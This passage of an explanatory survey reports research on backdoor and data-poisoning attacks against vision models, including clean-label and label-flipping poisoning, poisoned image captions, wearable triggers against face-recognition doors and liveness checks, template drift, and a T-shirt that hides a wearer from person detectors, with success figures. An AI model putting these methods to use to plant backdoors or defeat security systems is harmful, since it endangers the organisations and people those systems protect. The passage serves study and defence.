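The reason is that learning to use the patch would barely reduce the loss. If the target class is "bird" and the model already assigns that class a probability of 0.99 for a stamped picture of a bird, doing so could reduce the loss on that picture by only about 0.01, compared with about 6.9 for each photograph of the green glasses in the office example.

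Turner and colleagues therefore made the birds harder to recognize. One method used an image generator to mix in a little of another class. A more effective method added a small, calculated disturbance that misleads a separately trained classifier, though a person still sees a bird. The model then can't easily classify the picture from the bird alone, and the patch becomes the easiest feature for lowering the loss. With 75 such pictures, the attack success rate was above 50% for half of the classes, whereas patches on unaltered birds had no effect with fewer than 300 pictures. The poison had no apparent effect on clean accuracy unless the attacker altered every picture in the target class. In that case, the model relied on the patch so completely that it misclassified the whole class without it.

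Measurements during training support this explanation. The loss on the poisoned pictures was as low as on clean ones, but when Turner and colleagues removed the patch from the same pictures, the loss stayed high throughout. The model was relying on the patch and had learned little about the birds in those pictures.

Adding a little random noise to the bird pictures helped the attack, but noise heavy enough to wipe out the content ruined it, so difficulty alone isn't enough. Turner and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to follow the patch only weakly when the picture contains nothing else, whereas at test time the patch has to override a clearly visible truck. Disturbed pictures contain traces of other classes, so the model learns to follow the patch even when those traces point to a different answer.

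The attack also has to survive data augmentation, the common practice of randomly flipping and cropping training pictures. Augmentation made a patch in one corner almost useless, but a patch repeated in all four corners worked better with augmentation than without it. Turner and colleagues then made the four-corner patch faint in the training pictures and used it at full strength at test time. This attack succeeded with 300 poisoned pictures, or 0.6% of the training set.

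Clean-label attacks, which leave the labels correct, generally need a higher poisoning rate than attacks with false labels and succeed less often, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024).

### Poison aimed at one picture

Correctly labelled poison can also work without a trigger. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) tried to make a model misclassify one particular test picture that the attacker can't alter. They had in mind cases such as a staffed security desk, where a visitor can't put on strange glasses. By the narrower definition, this is targeted poisoning and not a backdoor.

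The attacker slightly alters a photograph of, for example, a dog until the network's internal representation of it nearly matches that of a chosen fish image. A person still sees a dog and labels it correctly. A model trained to classify the altered photograph as a dog may then classify the fish as a dog too.

Shafahi and colleagues attacked a classifier that told dogs from fish. The victim kept a pretrained network frozen and trained only its final layer, using about 1,800 photographs. Each of the 1,099 attempts used one poisoned photograph and a different target, and all of them succeeded. Average accuracy on other pictures fell by 0.2 points from 99.5%. The final layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than the number of training photographs, so it could fit the poisoned photograph as well as all the others. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that a 100% success rate is not generally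 possible.

One poisoned picture was not enough to change the target's class when the victim retrained the whole network, because the early layers adjusted until they separated the poisoned picture from the target again. Shafahi and colleagues then used 50 poisoned pictures, each made from a different original and overlaid with a faint image of the target. On CIFAR-10, this changed the predicted class for about 60% of the birds they targeted. A company that trains only the last layer of a downloaded network is therefore more vulnerable to this attack than one that retrains the whole network.

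### Changing only the labels

Some attackers can change the labels on training pictures but not the pictures themselves. This may happen when a company collects its own photographs and pays outside workers to label them. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, used a method called FLIP to show that false labels alone can plant a backdoor for a trigger that appears in none of the training pictures.

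Each labelled picture changes the network's parameters during training. A triggered truck labelled "deer" changes them so that the network becomes more likely to treat the trigger as a sign of a deer. A single false label on an ordinary picture has a different effect, but a suitable combination of false labels can produce nearly the same total change as triggered pictures, and FLIP searches for such a combination. Jha and colleagues found that the parameter updates resembled those of clean training for about the first 200 batches, then those of conventional poisoning.

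FLIP selects pictures by more than their resemblance to the trigger. When Jha and colleagues selected pictures by resemblance alone, the attack did about as well as when they chose trucks at random. Both approaches needed roughly ten times as many false labels as FLIP.

The next table gives their results on CIFAR-10 for a standard 32-layer network. The target class is "deer", and the attack success rates are for pictures of trucks. The wave is a faint ripple across the whole picture.

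| Labels changed | Clean accuracy (wave) | Success, wave | Success, patches in four corners | Success, three altered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 150 (0.3%) | 92.3% | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% |
| 300 (0.6%) | 92.1% | 54.9% | 95.3% | 6.0% |
| 500 (1%) | 91.7% | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 90.7% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% |
| 1,500 (3%) | 89.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% |

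The attack's success depends heavily on the trigger and the dataset. On TinyImageNet, the success rate for the wave trigger levelled off at about 57%. The attack was also weaker when Jha and colleagues used it on pictures from every class instead of just trucks.

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the experiment as part of a study of how to audit labels. With 1,500 of the 50,000 labels changed, the wave had a success rate of 99.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.6% to 89.5%. They also generated false labels for three new pairs of classes, with success rates between 94% and 99%. But a clean model already classifies about 6% of the triggered dogs as cats, so not all of the success on the dog-to-cat pair is due to the poison.

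Dey and Islam's result for the corner patch was 32.4%, compared with the published 99.9%. They used a patch in one corner, while Jha and colleagues had used patches in all four, so they did not test the same trigger. This difference may well explain the gap, but their single run can't confirm it.

The 3% of labels that are false are also concentrated in one class. Dey and Islam found 1,297 of the 1,500 false labels on pictures of trucks, about a quarter of all the trucks in the training set. Someone who looked through the truck pictures would soon notice the false labels, though a company that expects careless labelling might not suspect an attack.

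Labels can also come from another model. In knowledge distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs on clean images. An ordinary backdoor in the teacher doesn't transfer to the student. In an experiment by Jha and colleagues, the attack success rate was 99.9% on the teacher and 0.2% on the student. The student did learn the backdoor when they designed the teacher's outputs with a variant of FLIP that can adjust the probability of every class instead of only picking one label.

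### False captions

Many current vision models learn from pictures and captions collected from the web. These models turn each picture and caption into an embedding, and training moves matching pairs closer together and mismatched pairs further apart. To classify a new picture, the user compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a deer".

The poison here is a picture with a false caption. If enough pictures with the same patch have captions about deer, training moves the embedding of any picture with that patch towards the text about deer. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, poisoned 300 of the 3 million image-caption pairs in the Conceptual Captions dataset (0.01%), which was enough for a small patch to make the model misclassify test pictures. They needed only three false pairs to change the model's answer for one particular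 picture.

The share of poisoned pictures is far smaller than in most of the CIFAR-10 experiments because Conceptual Captions is 60 times larger, but the number is similar. Turner and colleagues also used 300 for their faint patch, and only 75 for a stamped patch with false labels. The attacker's position is different because, as Shafahi and colleagues pointed out for their own attack, someone can leave poisoned pictures on the web and wait for a program to collect them, without knowing anybody who works on the dataset.

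### Triggers that change with the picture

All the triggers so far add the same pattern to every picture. Wang, Li and Wong propose an attack in which a second network generates a different pattern for each picture and changes no pixel by more than 4 of the 256 brightness levels. The attacker then labels the altered pictures as the target class.

Their design rests on a formula for an ideal classifier trained on poisoned data. Let p(x) be how common a picture like x is among clean pictures, q(x) how common it is among triggered ones, and ρ the poisoning rate. If x would never belong to the target class honestly, the probability that the classifier gives to the target class is

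ρ·q(x) / ((1 − ρ)·p(x) + ρ·q(x))

At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, pictures like x have to be 199 times as common among triggered pictures as among clean ones before this probability reaches one half. The attacker can meet this condition with little poison by making triggered pictures unlike anything in the clean data, for example by adding green glasses that nobody on the staff wears. Wang, Li and Wong use a network to search for small disturbances with the same effect.

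The table compares their attack with SSBA, a 2021 attack that also alters each picture differently but doesn't choose the alterations in this way. GTSRB contains pictures of German road signs in 43 classes.

| Dataset | SSBA, 0.5% poison | SSBA, 5% poison | DSA, 0.5% poison | DSA, 5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.3% | 98.1% | 97.8% | 100% |
| GTSRB | 86.2% | 96.4% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
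| TinyImageNet | 50.2% | 99.9% | 98.4% | 100% |

DSA's advantage is therefore largest at the lower dose. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 91%, similar to that of the other attacks. DSA's backdoor was also harder to remove. After a standard repair, which retrains the model on a small set of clean pictures, DSA still succeeded 60% to 88% of the time on CIFAR-10, while none of the six other attacks succeeded more than 14% of the time.

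These figures come from a preprint, and some of its other entries look wrong. The results for one older attack at poisoning rates of 0.5% and 1% are identical on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, which is probably a copying error. Clean accuracy on GTSRB also varies between 87% and 96% with no clear relation to the attack or the poisoning rate, so differences of a few percentage points on that dataset mean little.

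### From image files to cameras

These experiments are useful because a researcher can train the same network with and without poisoned data and keep everything else the same. Any large difference between the two models must come from the poison, and varying the amount of poison shows how the effect grows. Neither is possible with a real incident, because nobody has an otherwise identical clean model for comparison.

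The conditions in these experiments are much simpler than those at a door or a fence. MNIST digits measure 28 by 28 pixels and CIFAR-10 pictures 32 by 32, and experimenters usually add the trigger to the test files exactly as they did to the training files. Gu and colleagues could scale their digital stickers to the size of each road sign, but couldn't tilt them to match because they had no record of the signs' angles. They also put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, which suggests that a physical trigger can work, but they tested only one sign on one occasion.

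The researchers also usually know how the victim will train the model. Jha and colleagues tested their attack when the attacker guesses wrong. False labels designed for the 32-layer network still succeeded 98% of the time on an 18-layer one. The attack weakened when the attacker had seen only part of the training pictures. With 1,500 false labels, it succeeded 40% of the time when the victim retrained only the last layer of a large pretrained network, as a company with few photographs might well do.

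## Experiments on face recognition for access control

An attacker at a door can't edit the picture after the camera takes it, so the trigger has to be something a person can wear or hold. The trigger also has to work at whatever angle and in whatever light the camera records it. The earliest experiments with worn triggers used closed-set classifiers like the one in the invented company. Most systems in use compare embeddings instead, and researchers have only recently begun to test backdoors against those.

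### Glasses on real faces

Chen and colleagues trained a nine-layer network on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. They pasted a picture of purple sunglasses onto 57 additional faces and labelled all 57 as one target person. The network then identified about 90% of the test faces with the same sunglasses pasted on as that person. Its accuracy on clean images was between 97.5% and 98.0%, about the same as without poisoning. Their headline figure of about fifty poisoned photographs comes from this experiment, in which they added the sunglasses to every triggered picture by editing the image file.

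Fifty-seven photographs are less than 0.01% of that training set, but each person had about 470 frames on average, so the poisoned photographs made up roughly a ninth of the pictures under the target's name.

When the attacker used a faint overlay to make the poison hard to see in the training pictures, success depended heavily on the choice of glasses. Fifty-seven poisoned pictures were still enough for the purple sunglasses, but the same number gave a large pair of thin black frames a success rate of only 7%. Getting every pair above 90% took 577 poisoned pictures. Chen and colleagues suggest that sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the area around the eyes.

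The physical test used a real pair of black sunglasses and a real pair of reading glasses with red frames. Five friends wore each pair and posed at five angles, which gave 50 photographs. For each pair, the researchers left out one friend at a time and poisoned the training data with the 20 photographs of the other four, plus up to 180 edited pictures. They then tested the network on the five photographs of the friend they had left out, whose face was not in the training data. Each test photograph therefore counted for 20 percentage points.

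With the sunglasses, two of the five friends reached 100% success after 40 poisoned pictures, while the other three were still below 100% after 200. The reading glasses did worse. After 80 poisoned pictures, they worked for every wearer, but for some perhaps at only one of the five angles. In a variant where the edited pictures showed the glasses at full strength, one wearer succeeded at only two angles after 200 poisoned pictures. Some of the successful photographs showed little more than the side of the glasses.

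The same wearer succeeded at four of five angles, with only 40 poisoned pictures, when the victim retrained just the last layer of a large pretrained face network. The clean pretrained layers had made the backdoor harder to plant with pasted sunglasses, raising the number of poisoned pictures needed for 90% success from about 57 to between 115 and 230, but they gave no clear protection against real glasses. Five photographs per person are too few to estimate anyone's success rate, but they show that an ordinary pair of glasses can trigger the backdoor on a stranger's face, and that the 90% figure doesn't apply to real reading glasses.

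### Seven objects and ten volunteers

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. They photographed ten volunteers with a phone, indoors and outdoors, and collected 535 ordinary photographs and 2,670 with one of seven objects on or near the face. They took three face-recognition networks already trained on a large collection of faces and retrained the last two layers of each to tell the volunteers apart. Poisoned photographs made up 25% of the training set, and each volunteer was the target in turn. The table gives the average attack success rate, with clean accuracy in brackets.

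| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% (98%) | 96% (90%) | 98% (90%) |
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) | 100% (100%) |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 95% (92%) | 99% (90%) |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 95% (93%) | 99% (90%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 81% (94%) | 95% (97%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 98% (94%) | 99% (100%) |
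| Clip-on earrings | 69% (92%) | 85% (63%) | 58% (89%) |

Every trigger except earrings had a success rate above 90% on VGG16 and ResNet50. Wenger and colleagues give the same summary for all their results, but white tape reached only 81% on DenseNet. They also call the effect on clean accuracy negligible, which fits VGG16 better than the other two networks. Clean models were 99% to 100% accurate, but a ResNet50 with the dots or a tattoo as its trigger misidentified about one ordinary photograph in ten, and a company's staff would soon report such errors. The sunglasses were the only trigger that worked on all three networks with almost no loss of accuracy.

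The earrings may have failed because of their size, appearance or position. Size is an unlikely reason, since the tattoos were about as small and worked well. To test the other two, the researchers moved the objects digitally and trained new VGG16 models. Earrings had a success rate of 99% on the face and 69% beside it. Off the face, the success rate fell from 99% to 81% for sunglasses and from 98% to 72% for the bandana. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the network's answer also suggested that position was the reason, because the network still relied on facial features after training with the earrings.

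The trigger's position therefore matters more than its appearance, at least for networks trained this way. Only the last two layers could change, and the earlier layers had learned from ordinary faces, where whatever surrounds the face helps little in telling people apart. A network trained on the earrings from the start might learn them more easily, but Wenger and colleagues did not test one.

They conclude that an attacker needs to poison 15% to 25% of the training data. This is a far larger share than in Chen and colleagues' result, but the numbers of poisoned images are closer. With about 430 clean training photographs, a rate of 25% means about 140 poisoned ones, two and a half times as many as Chen and colleagues' 57 images with pasted sunglasses, in a training set about a thousand times smaller than theirs.

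An insider may have access to only some of the staff's photographs. To imitate this, Wenger and colleagues combined their ten volunteers with 65 public figures, poisoned a quarter of the volunteers' photographs and chose a public figure as the target. Sunglasses still worked every time and the bandana 98% of the time, but the success rate fell to 85% for the dots and 68% for the white tape. In another test they pasted sunglasses and bandanas onto the training photographs, then photographed people wearing the real objects. The real objects worked about as well as the pasted ones, which suggests that an attacker doesn't always need to photograph anybody. Chen and colleagues had found that their faint overlays worked with real glasses only if some of the poison was real photographs, a difference that the fainter training trigger may explain.

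### What happens at the door

Unlike a classifier that chooses among ten names, a typical door system contains several models, none of which has to learn the employees' names. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe a standard sequence. A detector first returns a box around the face and the positions of landmarks such as the eyes. Ordinary software uses the landmarks to rotate and crop the face so that the eyes are always in the same place. A liveness check then estimates whether the face belongs to a living person or appears on a printed photograph or a screen. If the face passes, an embedding model turns it into an embedding of 512 numbers, and the last step compares this with the embeddings of enrolled people.

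With e for the visitor's embedding, s for a stored one and d for the distance between them, the door opens if

d(e, s) ≤ δ

Raising the threshold δ increases the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts. Lowering it increases the false non-match rate, the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that the system rejects. The system makes one comparison if the visitor presents a badge, and otherwise compares the visitor with everyone enrolled.

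The insider's fifty photographs play no part in training this system. The manufacturer trained the embedding model on thousands of other people, with their names as the classes, then discarded the layer that chose among the names and kept the part that produces the embeddings. "Employee 17" was never a class, so nobody could falsely label a training photograph with his name.

An attacker who poisons the manufacturer's data can still make the model map every face with green glasses to the same region of the embedding space. This opens a door only if the company has stored an employee's embedding in or near that region. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an embedding were a direction on a dial and the door accepted differences of up to 60 degrees. Employee 17's stored direction is 0 degrees and a stranger's is 85, so the door stays shut. The backdoor moves anyone in green glasses to about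 200 degrees. With the glasses on, the stranger's direction is 205, which is 155 degrees from Employee 17's, so the door still stays shut. If another employee had enrolled in the same glasses, with a stored direction of 198, the difference would be 7 degrees and the stranger would get in under that employee's name.

Le Roux and colleagues call this an all-to-one attack. It requires an accomplice on the staff as well as a poisoned model. To pass as a particular person who enrolled in the normal way, an attacker needs a one-to-one attack, which ties the trigger to that person during training. To do that by poisoning alone, the attacker would have to add images of Employee 17's face to the manufacturer's training set.

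### Can poisoned data alone backdoor an embedding model?

Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, found that backdoors designed for classifiers transfer poorly. They trained poisoned classifiers on 5 to 100 people, then used the embeddings to compare faces in two large public collections. In one test, the trigger was a hat, the training set had 100 people, and the threshold accepted one wrong pair in 1,000. The four networks rejected 41% to 63% of genuine pairs without the hat, and the hat failed to produce the intended false match in 26% to 86% of cases.

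On the best of the four networks, the hat worked about three times in four. The attacker's larger problem is that no company would install a system that turned away two-fifths of its staff.

Voth and colleagues propose a new loss function, called Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss. Dane (2023) describes its two parts in *Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, a bachelor's thesis that contains an earlier form of the method. One part keeps the embeddings normal when the trigger is absent, and the other produces the false match when the trigger is present. Dane calls the result highly effective. The method requires control of the training itself, so an outsourced developer could use it but a supplier of photographs could not.

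Le Roux and colleagues argue that this control is unnecessary. They took five embedding models trained on MS1MV2, a large public collection of faces, and continued training them with 5% of the photographs poisoned. Each poisoned photograph contained the trigger and was labeled as one target identity, and the loss function was the usual one for such models. Afterwards, photographs of two different people with the same trigger matched nearly 100% of the time on most test collections. The models whose training succeeded still recognized ordinary faces about as well as before.

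The two results probably differ because the clean training data differed. Training a network on at most 100 people does little to preserve the features that distinguish everybody else, with or without poison. Le Roux and colleagues kept the full collection of identities and a loss that pushes different people's embeddings well apart. Voth and colleagues' experiment is therefore better evidence about small classifiers than about what a poisoned supplier dataset could do.

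Le Roux and colleagues also looked for the lowest poisoning rate that worked on one of the five models, using a small square as the trigger. At 0.05%, the attack's success rate was above 99% on every test collection. At 0.01%, it was never above 4.2%. The model was trained on batches of 1,024 photographs, so about one batch in two contained a poisoned photograph at the higher rate, and about one in ten at the lower rate. The researchers think that the model forgets the trigger when the gaps between poisoned batches are too long. If they are right, the share of poisoned photographs matters here, whereas in the language-model experiments the number mattered. However, they varied the poisoning rate on only one training set, so their results can't separate the effect of the share from that of the number.

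A backdoor that needed no accomplice would be much more dangerous. *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021) proposed one whose trigger makes the wearer match any enrolled person. According to Le Roux and colleagues, such attacks have worked on networks that compare two faces side by side. In their own study of embedding models, the success rate never exceeded 15.2%, even when the attacker could alter the loss function. The rates were highest for the models that had learned their ordinary task least well. This makes sense geometrically, because a single embedding can't be close to those of many people if the model has learned to keep them far apart.

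### One poisoned model among several

Two matching embeddings open a door only if the earlier stages let both faces through. Le Roux and colleagues built 20 complete systems from two detectors, two liveness checks and the five embedding models, and poisoned one model at a time. They tested the systems on 2,048 faces of 256 people. Their overall measure, the survival rate, is a product:

survival rate = share of faces detected × share judged live × share of pairs that match

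The table shows results for one of the 20 systems. In every row, the software added the trigger to the picture files of both the enrolled person and the visitor before the first stage.

| Poisoned model and trigger | Detected | Judged live | Matched | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding model, small square | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Embedding model, faint wave over the face | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
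| Liveness check, glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Liveness check, faint wave over the face | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Detector, faint wave over the face | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |

So a backdoor that worked almost perfectly in isolation succeeded only one time in five in the complete system. The square didn't affect the detector, but the clean liveness check rejected about four out of five faces with the square as fakes. Without the square, the check seems to have accepted 96% of live faces. The paper lists 96% as the rejection rate, which can't be right for a model that performed well when tested on its own.

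The highest figure comes from a poisoned detector. The backdoor makes it report the landmarks as if the face were tilted by 30 degrees, so the software that should straighten the face twists it instead. The later models receive a distorted picture unlike anything in their training, and they mostly accept it as live and match it with other distorted pictures. This happens even when the embedding model isn't poisoned.

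Most of the wave's effect seems to come from obscuring the face rather than from poisoning. The clean embedding model in the fourth row of the table matched 89.6% of pairs of different people when both had the wave over their faces, and the poisoned model in the second row matched 95.3%. The comparison is rough because the two rows use different photographs. For the square, nearly all of the effect is due to the backdoor, since the poisoned model matched 97.8% of pairs and a clean model matched only 2.9% of pairs that had a similar square. The square is also more practical to wear because it could be a sticker, whereas the wave has to cover the whole face.

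The same study includes a small physical experiment. The researchers photographed a beige sticky note at 20 angles, used those pictures to poison an embedding model, and asked ten people to hold the note up in front of a webcam. They collected pictures in nine sessions over two days. The survival rate was about 70% when both pictures in a pair came from the same day and about 20% when they came from different days. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in conditions such as lighting.

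The lower figure is more relevant to a door, because people normally enrol on one day and come to work on others. The trigger also failed when fingers covered two sides of the note, when somebody drew a large circle on it, or when squeezing it made the light fall unevenly. An attacker who can try several times would succeed more than 20% of the time, but perhaps not much more if the light is wrong for every attempt.

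A printed pattern did better in another physical test, with a survival rate above 95%. In that test the poisoned model was the detector, which reported the pattern as a face. The accomplice and the attacker presented the same sheet of paper, so the system in effect enrolled the sheet and later recognized it. A receptionist watching the enrolment would probably question the use of the sheet.

### Poisoning the liveness check

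A good photograph of an enrolled employee already produces nearly the same embedding as the one on file, and the liveness check is meant to reject such a photograph when someone holds it up to the camera. A backdoor in that check could therefore help an attacker impersonate an honestly enrolled employee without an accomplice on the staff.

In the laboratory, false labels make it easy to plant a backdoor in a model that tells live faces from fakes. Le Roux and colleagues added a trigger to pictures of fakes, making up 10% of the training pictures, and labelled them "live". Tested alone, the two poisoned models accepted between 99.9% and 100% of fakes with the trigger, whether it was a patch, a pair of glasses or a faint wave. One patch, an optimized pattern, almost never worked in the complete system, probably because cropping and rotating the face damaged it.

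Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025), in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, tried the harder version with correct labels. Their trigger is one particular recording of a person's face, played on a screen. The attacker uses a network normally used to disguise people's identities to hide features of that recording in photographs of live faces. The altered photographs still look like the original live faces to a person, so the label "live" is correct. The attacker replaces the originals with the altered photographs, hoping the liveness check will learn to associate the hidden features with live faces.

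This required a large amount of poisoned data. The table shows the main results for two liveness checks, STDN and PatchNet, on two public datasets of real and faked faces. The error rate is the average of the share of fakes accepted and the share of live faces rejected.

| Collection and liveness check | Poisoning rate | Error rate, clean | Error rate, poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
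| SiW, STDN | 50% | 12.7% | 19.1% | 100% |
| SiW, PatchNet | 60% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 100% |
| OULU-NPU, PatchNet | 80% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 43% |

The paper's text describes the change in error in the first of these experiments as almost nothing, but its figures show that the error rose by half. The first experiment may also have been easier than the others. Its trigger was a face on a screen, and the liveness check had been trained only on printed fakes, so it had seen no examples of a face on a screen labelled as fake.

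The poisoning rates are probably shares of the live photographs, since those are the ones the attacker replaces. Someone who can replace half of them is in practice the supplier of the dataset, so Iwamatsu and colleagues' result is most relevant to a company that buys its liveness data from a single source and checks it by eye. The result covers only the liveness check. Neither study tested whether a photograph containing the trigger passes the check and still matches an honestly enrolled employee. A pair of glasses across the eyes might prevent that match.

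### Correct labels and makeup

In a closed-set system, the employee who wants to help a stranger may control only his own photographs. He could wear the green glasses in some of them, and all the labels would be true. *Wicked Oddities* studies an attacker in this position, who supplies data for the target class and knows nothing about the model or the other classes. The model can already recognize the employee from his face, so it gains little by learning about the glasses. Turner and colleagues met the same difficulty with birds. *Wicked Oddities* addresses it by choosing which of the attacker's pictures to poison, and reports higher success rates on several benchmark datasets.

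Le Roux and colleagues also tested poisoning with correctly labelled images on embedding models. In the system from the earlier table, the small square produced matches in 4.1% of pairs, against 97.8% with false labels. A large mask pattern produced matches in about 98% of pairs with either kind of label. But a mask covers much of the face, and a related pattern produced almost as many matches on an unpoisoned model, so the poisoning may have contributed little.

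Makeup is a less conspicuous trigger than glasses. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) uses the example of MakeupAttack, a method in which the attacker's photographs show subtle, natural-looking makeup and are falsely labeled with the target's name. Software adds the makeup to the photographs, and no one has yet shown that a person could reproduce it closely enough for a door camera. Researchers have begun to look for such natural triggers. *From Detection to Correction* proposes screening face images, and *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) describes searching a compromised network for the object that activates it.

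### Poisoned enrolments and drifting templates

An attacker can get a similar result without altering the training data or the model. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes FIBA, an attack on the enrolment database. The attacker designs a mask pattern that dominates the embedding, so that a clean model gives similar embeddings to everyone who wears it. An accomplice enrols while wearing the mask. After this single enrolment, anyone wearing the same mask can match the accomplice's record.

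Le Roux and colleagues ran this attack on the same system they used to test their backdoors. Its survival rate was 23.6%, slightly above the 19.8% for a poisoned embedding model with a small square as the trigger. Both attacks need an accomplice who enrols with the trigger, so an attacker with an accomplice gains little by also poisoning the model. The main benefit of poisoning is that the trigger can be smaller, because the FIBA pattern covers a large part of the face.

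*Biometric Backdoors* (2019) examined a slower method. Some systems update a person's stored embedding, or template, after each successful visit to keep up with changes such as ageing or a new beard. An attacker can present a series of faces, each just close enough to the stored template to be accepted and a little closer to the attacker's own face. The template drifts with every update until the system accepts the attacker as well as the employee. In the dial example, a template at 0 degrees might move to 20, then to 40, until a face at 85 is within the limit. By the end the attacker needs no trigger, and both the model and the original enrolment are genuine.

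All these attacks can let a stranger through the door, but a safeguard against one may do nothing against another. Checking where the training data came from can't reveal a mask in an enrolment photograph. A guard who makes people take off masks and glasses before they enrol would stop both FIBA and the accomplice that an all-to-one backdoor needs, but would do nothing about drift. The company can limit drift by keeping the first template and refusing updates that move too far from it, or by switching off automatic updates. Enrolment controls don't stop an attacker who has poisoned the liveness check and holds up a picture of an honest employee, so the company has to rely on checking the training data or testing the model.

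### How close the experiments come to an installed door

There is strong evidence that ordinary objects can trigger backdoors in laboratory face classifiers. Two independent groups planted such backdoors, and the better triggers worked on real faces in most of the photographs. A company that trains its own classifier on staff photographs is much like the victims in those experiments, except that its camera is fixed and its staff come back every day for years.

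For a complete system that compares embeddings, the evidence comes mainly from one study. It shows that one poisoned model can be enough, but most of its results involve edited files, and all its main attacks need an accomplice. The study also used simple liveness checks because manufacturers keep the better ones private. Adding an image quality filter had mixed effects in the test of poisoned embedding models. The survival rate fell from about 70% to 30% for the faint wave, but rose from about 20% to 51% for the small square and to about 45% for the mask pattern. In the physical test of the sticky note, with ten people and a webcam, the rate was about 20% across days.

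None of these experiments poisoned the training data of an access-control product and then tested the product on people at a door where it was in use. The closest work is the FIBA study on enrolment, which reports tests on five commercial services and three devices, all with models that the researchers had not poisoned. A realistic test of poisoned data would have to introduce the data at the manufacturer, then check whether the backdoor survives any cleaning and retraining before delivery and works at a camera the attacker has never used.

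## Experiments on person detectors for perimeter surveillance

An attacker at a fence only has to prevent an alarm, while one at a door has to match somebody's record. The attacker at the fence therefore needs neither an accomplice on the staff nor a resemblance to anyone, only a cloaking backdoor, which makes a person detector miss whoever has the trigger. The main evidence that ordinary clothing can be the trigger comes from *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025), which used a T-shirt that cost about $3.50.

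### How a missing box teaches cloaking

A detector learns from photographs in which somebody has drawn a box around each object and named its class. Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, write the label of a photograph as a list with one entry per object:

[c, a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂]

Here c is the class, such as "person", (a₁, b₁) is the top left corner of the box, and (a₂, b₂) is the bottom right corner. A photograph of two people has two entries. To teach cloaking, the attacker deletes the entry for the person with the trigger and keeps the other. The label now wrongly omits a person, but a checker may take this for an ordinary oversight, since honest annotators miss people too.

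What the deletion does depends on the type of detector. A one-stage detector, such as those in the YOLO series, divides the picture into a grid and predicts everything in a single pass. Each candidate box gets a position, a confidence that it contains an object, and a probability for each class. Yin, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor*, write the loss for one such detector, YOLOv5, as

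loss = α·L(class) + β·L(confidence) + γ·L(box)

where α, β and γ are fixed weights. The class and box terms count only where there is an object to compare with. Deleting an entry therefore removes them for that person, but the confidence term remains, and it now penalises the detector for reporting anything there. With a logarithmic loss, a confidence of 0.95 in the unlisted person costs about 3.0, and a confidence of 0.05 costs about 0.05. The detector can't reduce the loss by ignoring people in general, because thousands of others in the training set do have boxes. It can reduce it by treating the trigger as a sign that nobody is there.

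A two-stage detector, such as Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions that might contain an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. The first stage learns from a sample of 256 candidate regions per photograph. Some overlap a labelled object, and the rest are random background regions. A person without a labelled box counts as background, along with the walls, sky and ground, so the sample may include little or nothing of that person. Ma and colleagues think this is why poisoned data has less effect on Faster R-CNN.

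Chan and colleagues introduced the missing-box attack and three others, which create a false object or change the class of real ones. Their attacker publishes a poisoned dataset but has no access to the training. They reported high success rates on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. However, they pasted the triggers into image files and, according to Ma and colleagues, poisoned up to 20% of the data.

### A T-shirt in front of a camera

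The T-shirt, from an online shop, is blue with a cartoon bear on it. Ma and colleagues filmed three volunteers in this shirt and in black and yellow versions with the same bear, then drew boxes around everyone except the person in blue. This gave them 502 poisoned images, and they added 50 more taken in poor light or at longer distances. They mixed these 552 images with 14,041 ordinary photographs of 20 kinds of object. The paper gives the poisoning rate as about 3%, though the 552 images make up 3.8% of the set.

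The test used 19 videos filmed with a phone at 60 frames a second, totaling about 11,800 frames. Nobody who wore the trigger in the videos had appeared in the training images. The table shows the share of frames in which each of three one-stage detectors failed to report the wearer.

| Scene | Greatest distance | People in view | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors, 3 videos | 2 m | 2–3 | 90.5% | 94.7% | 100% |
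| Corridor, partly backlit, 1 video | 5 m | 2 | 98.1% | 100% | 91.4% |
| Camera moving around a standing person, 1 video | 1 m | 2 | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Open ground in sunshine, 5 videos | 7 m | 2–6 | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.4% |
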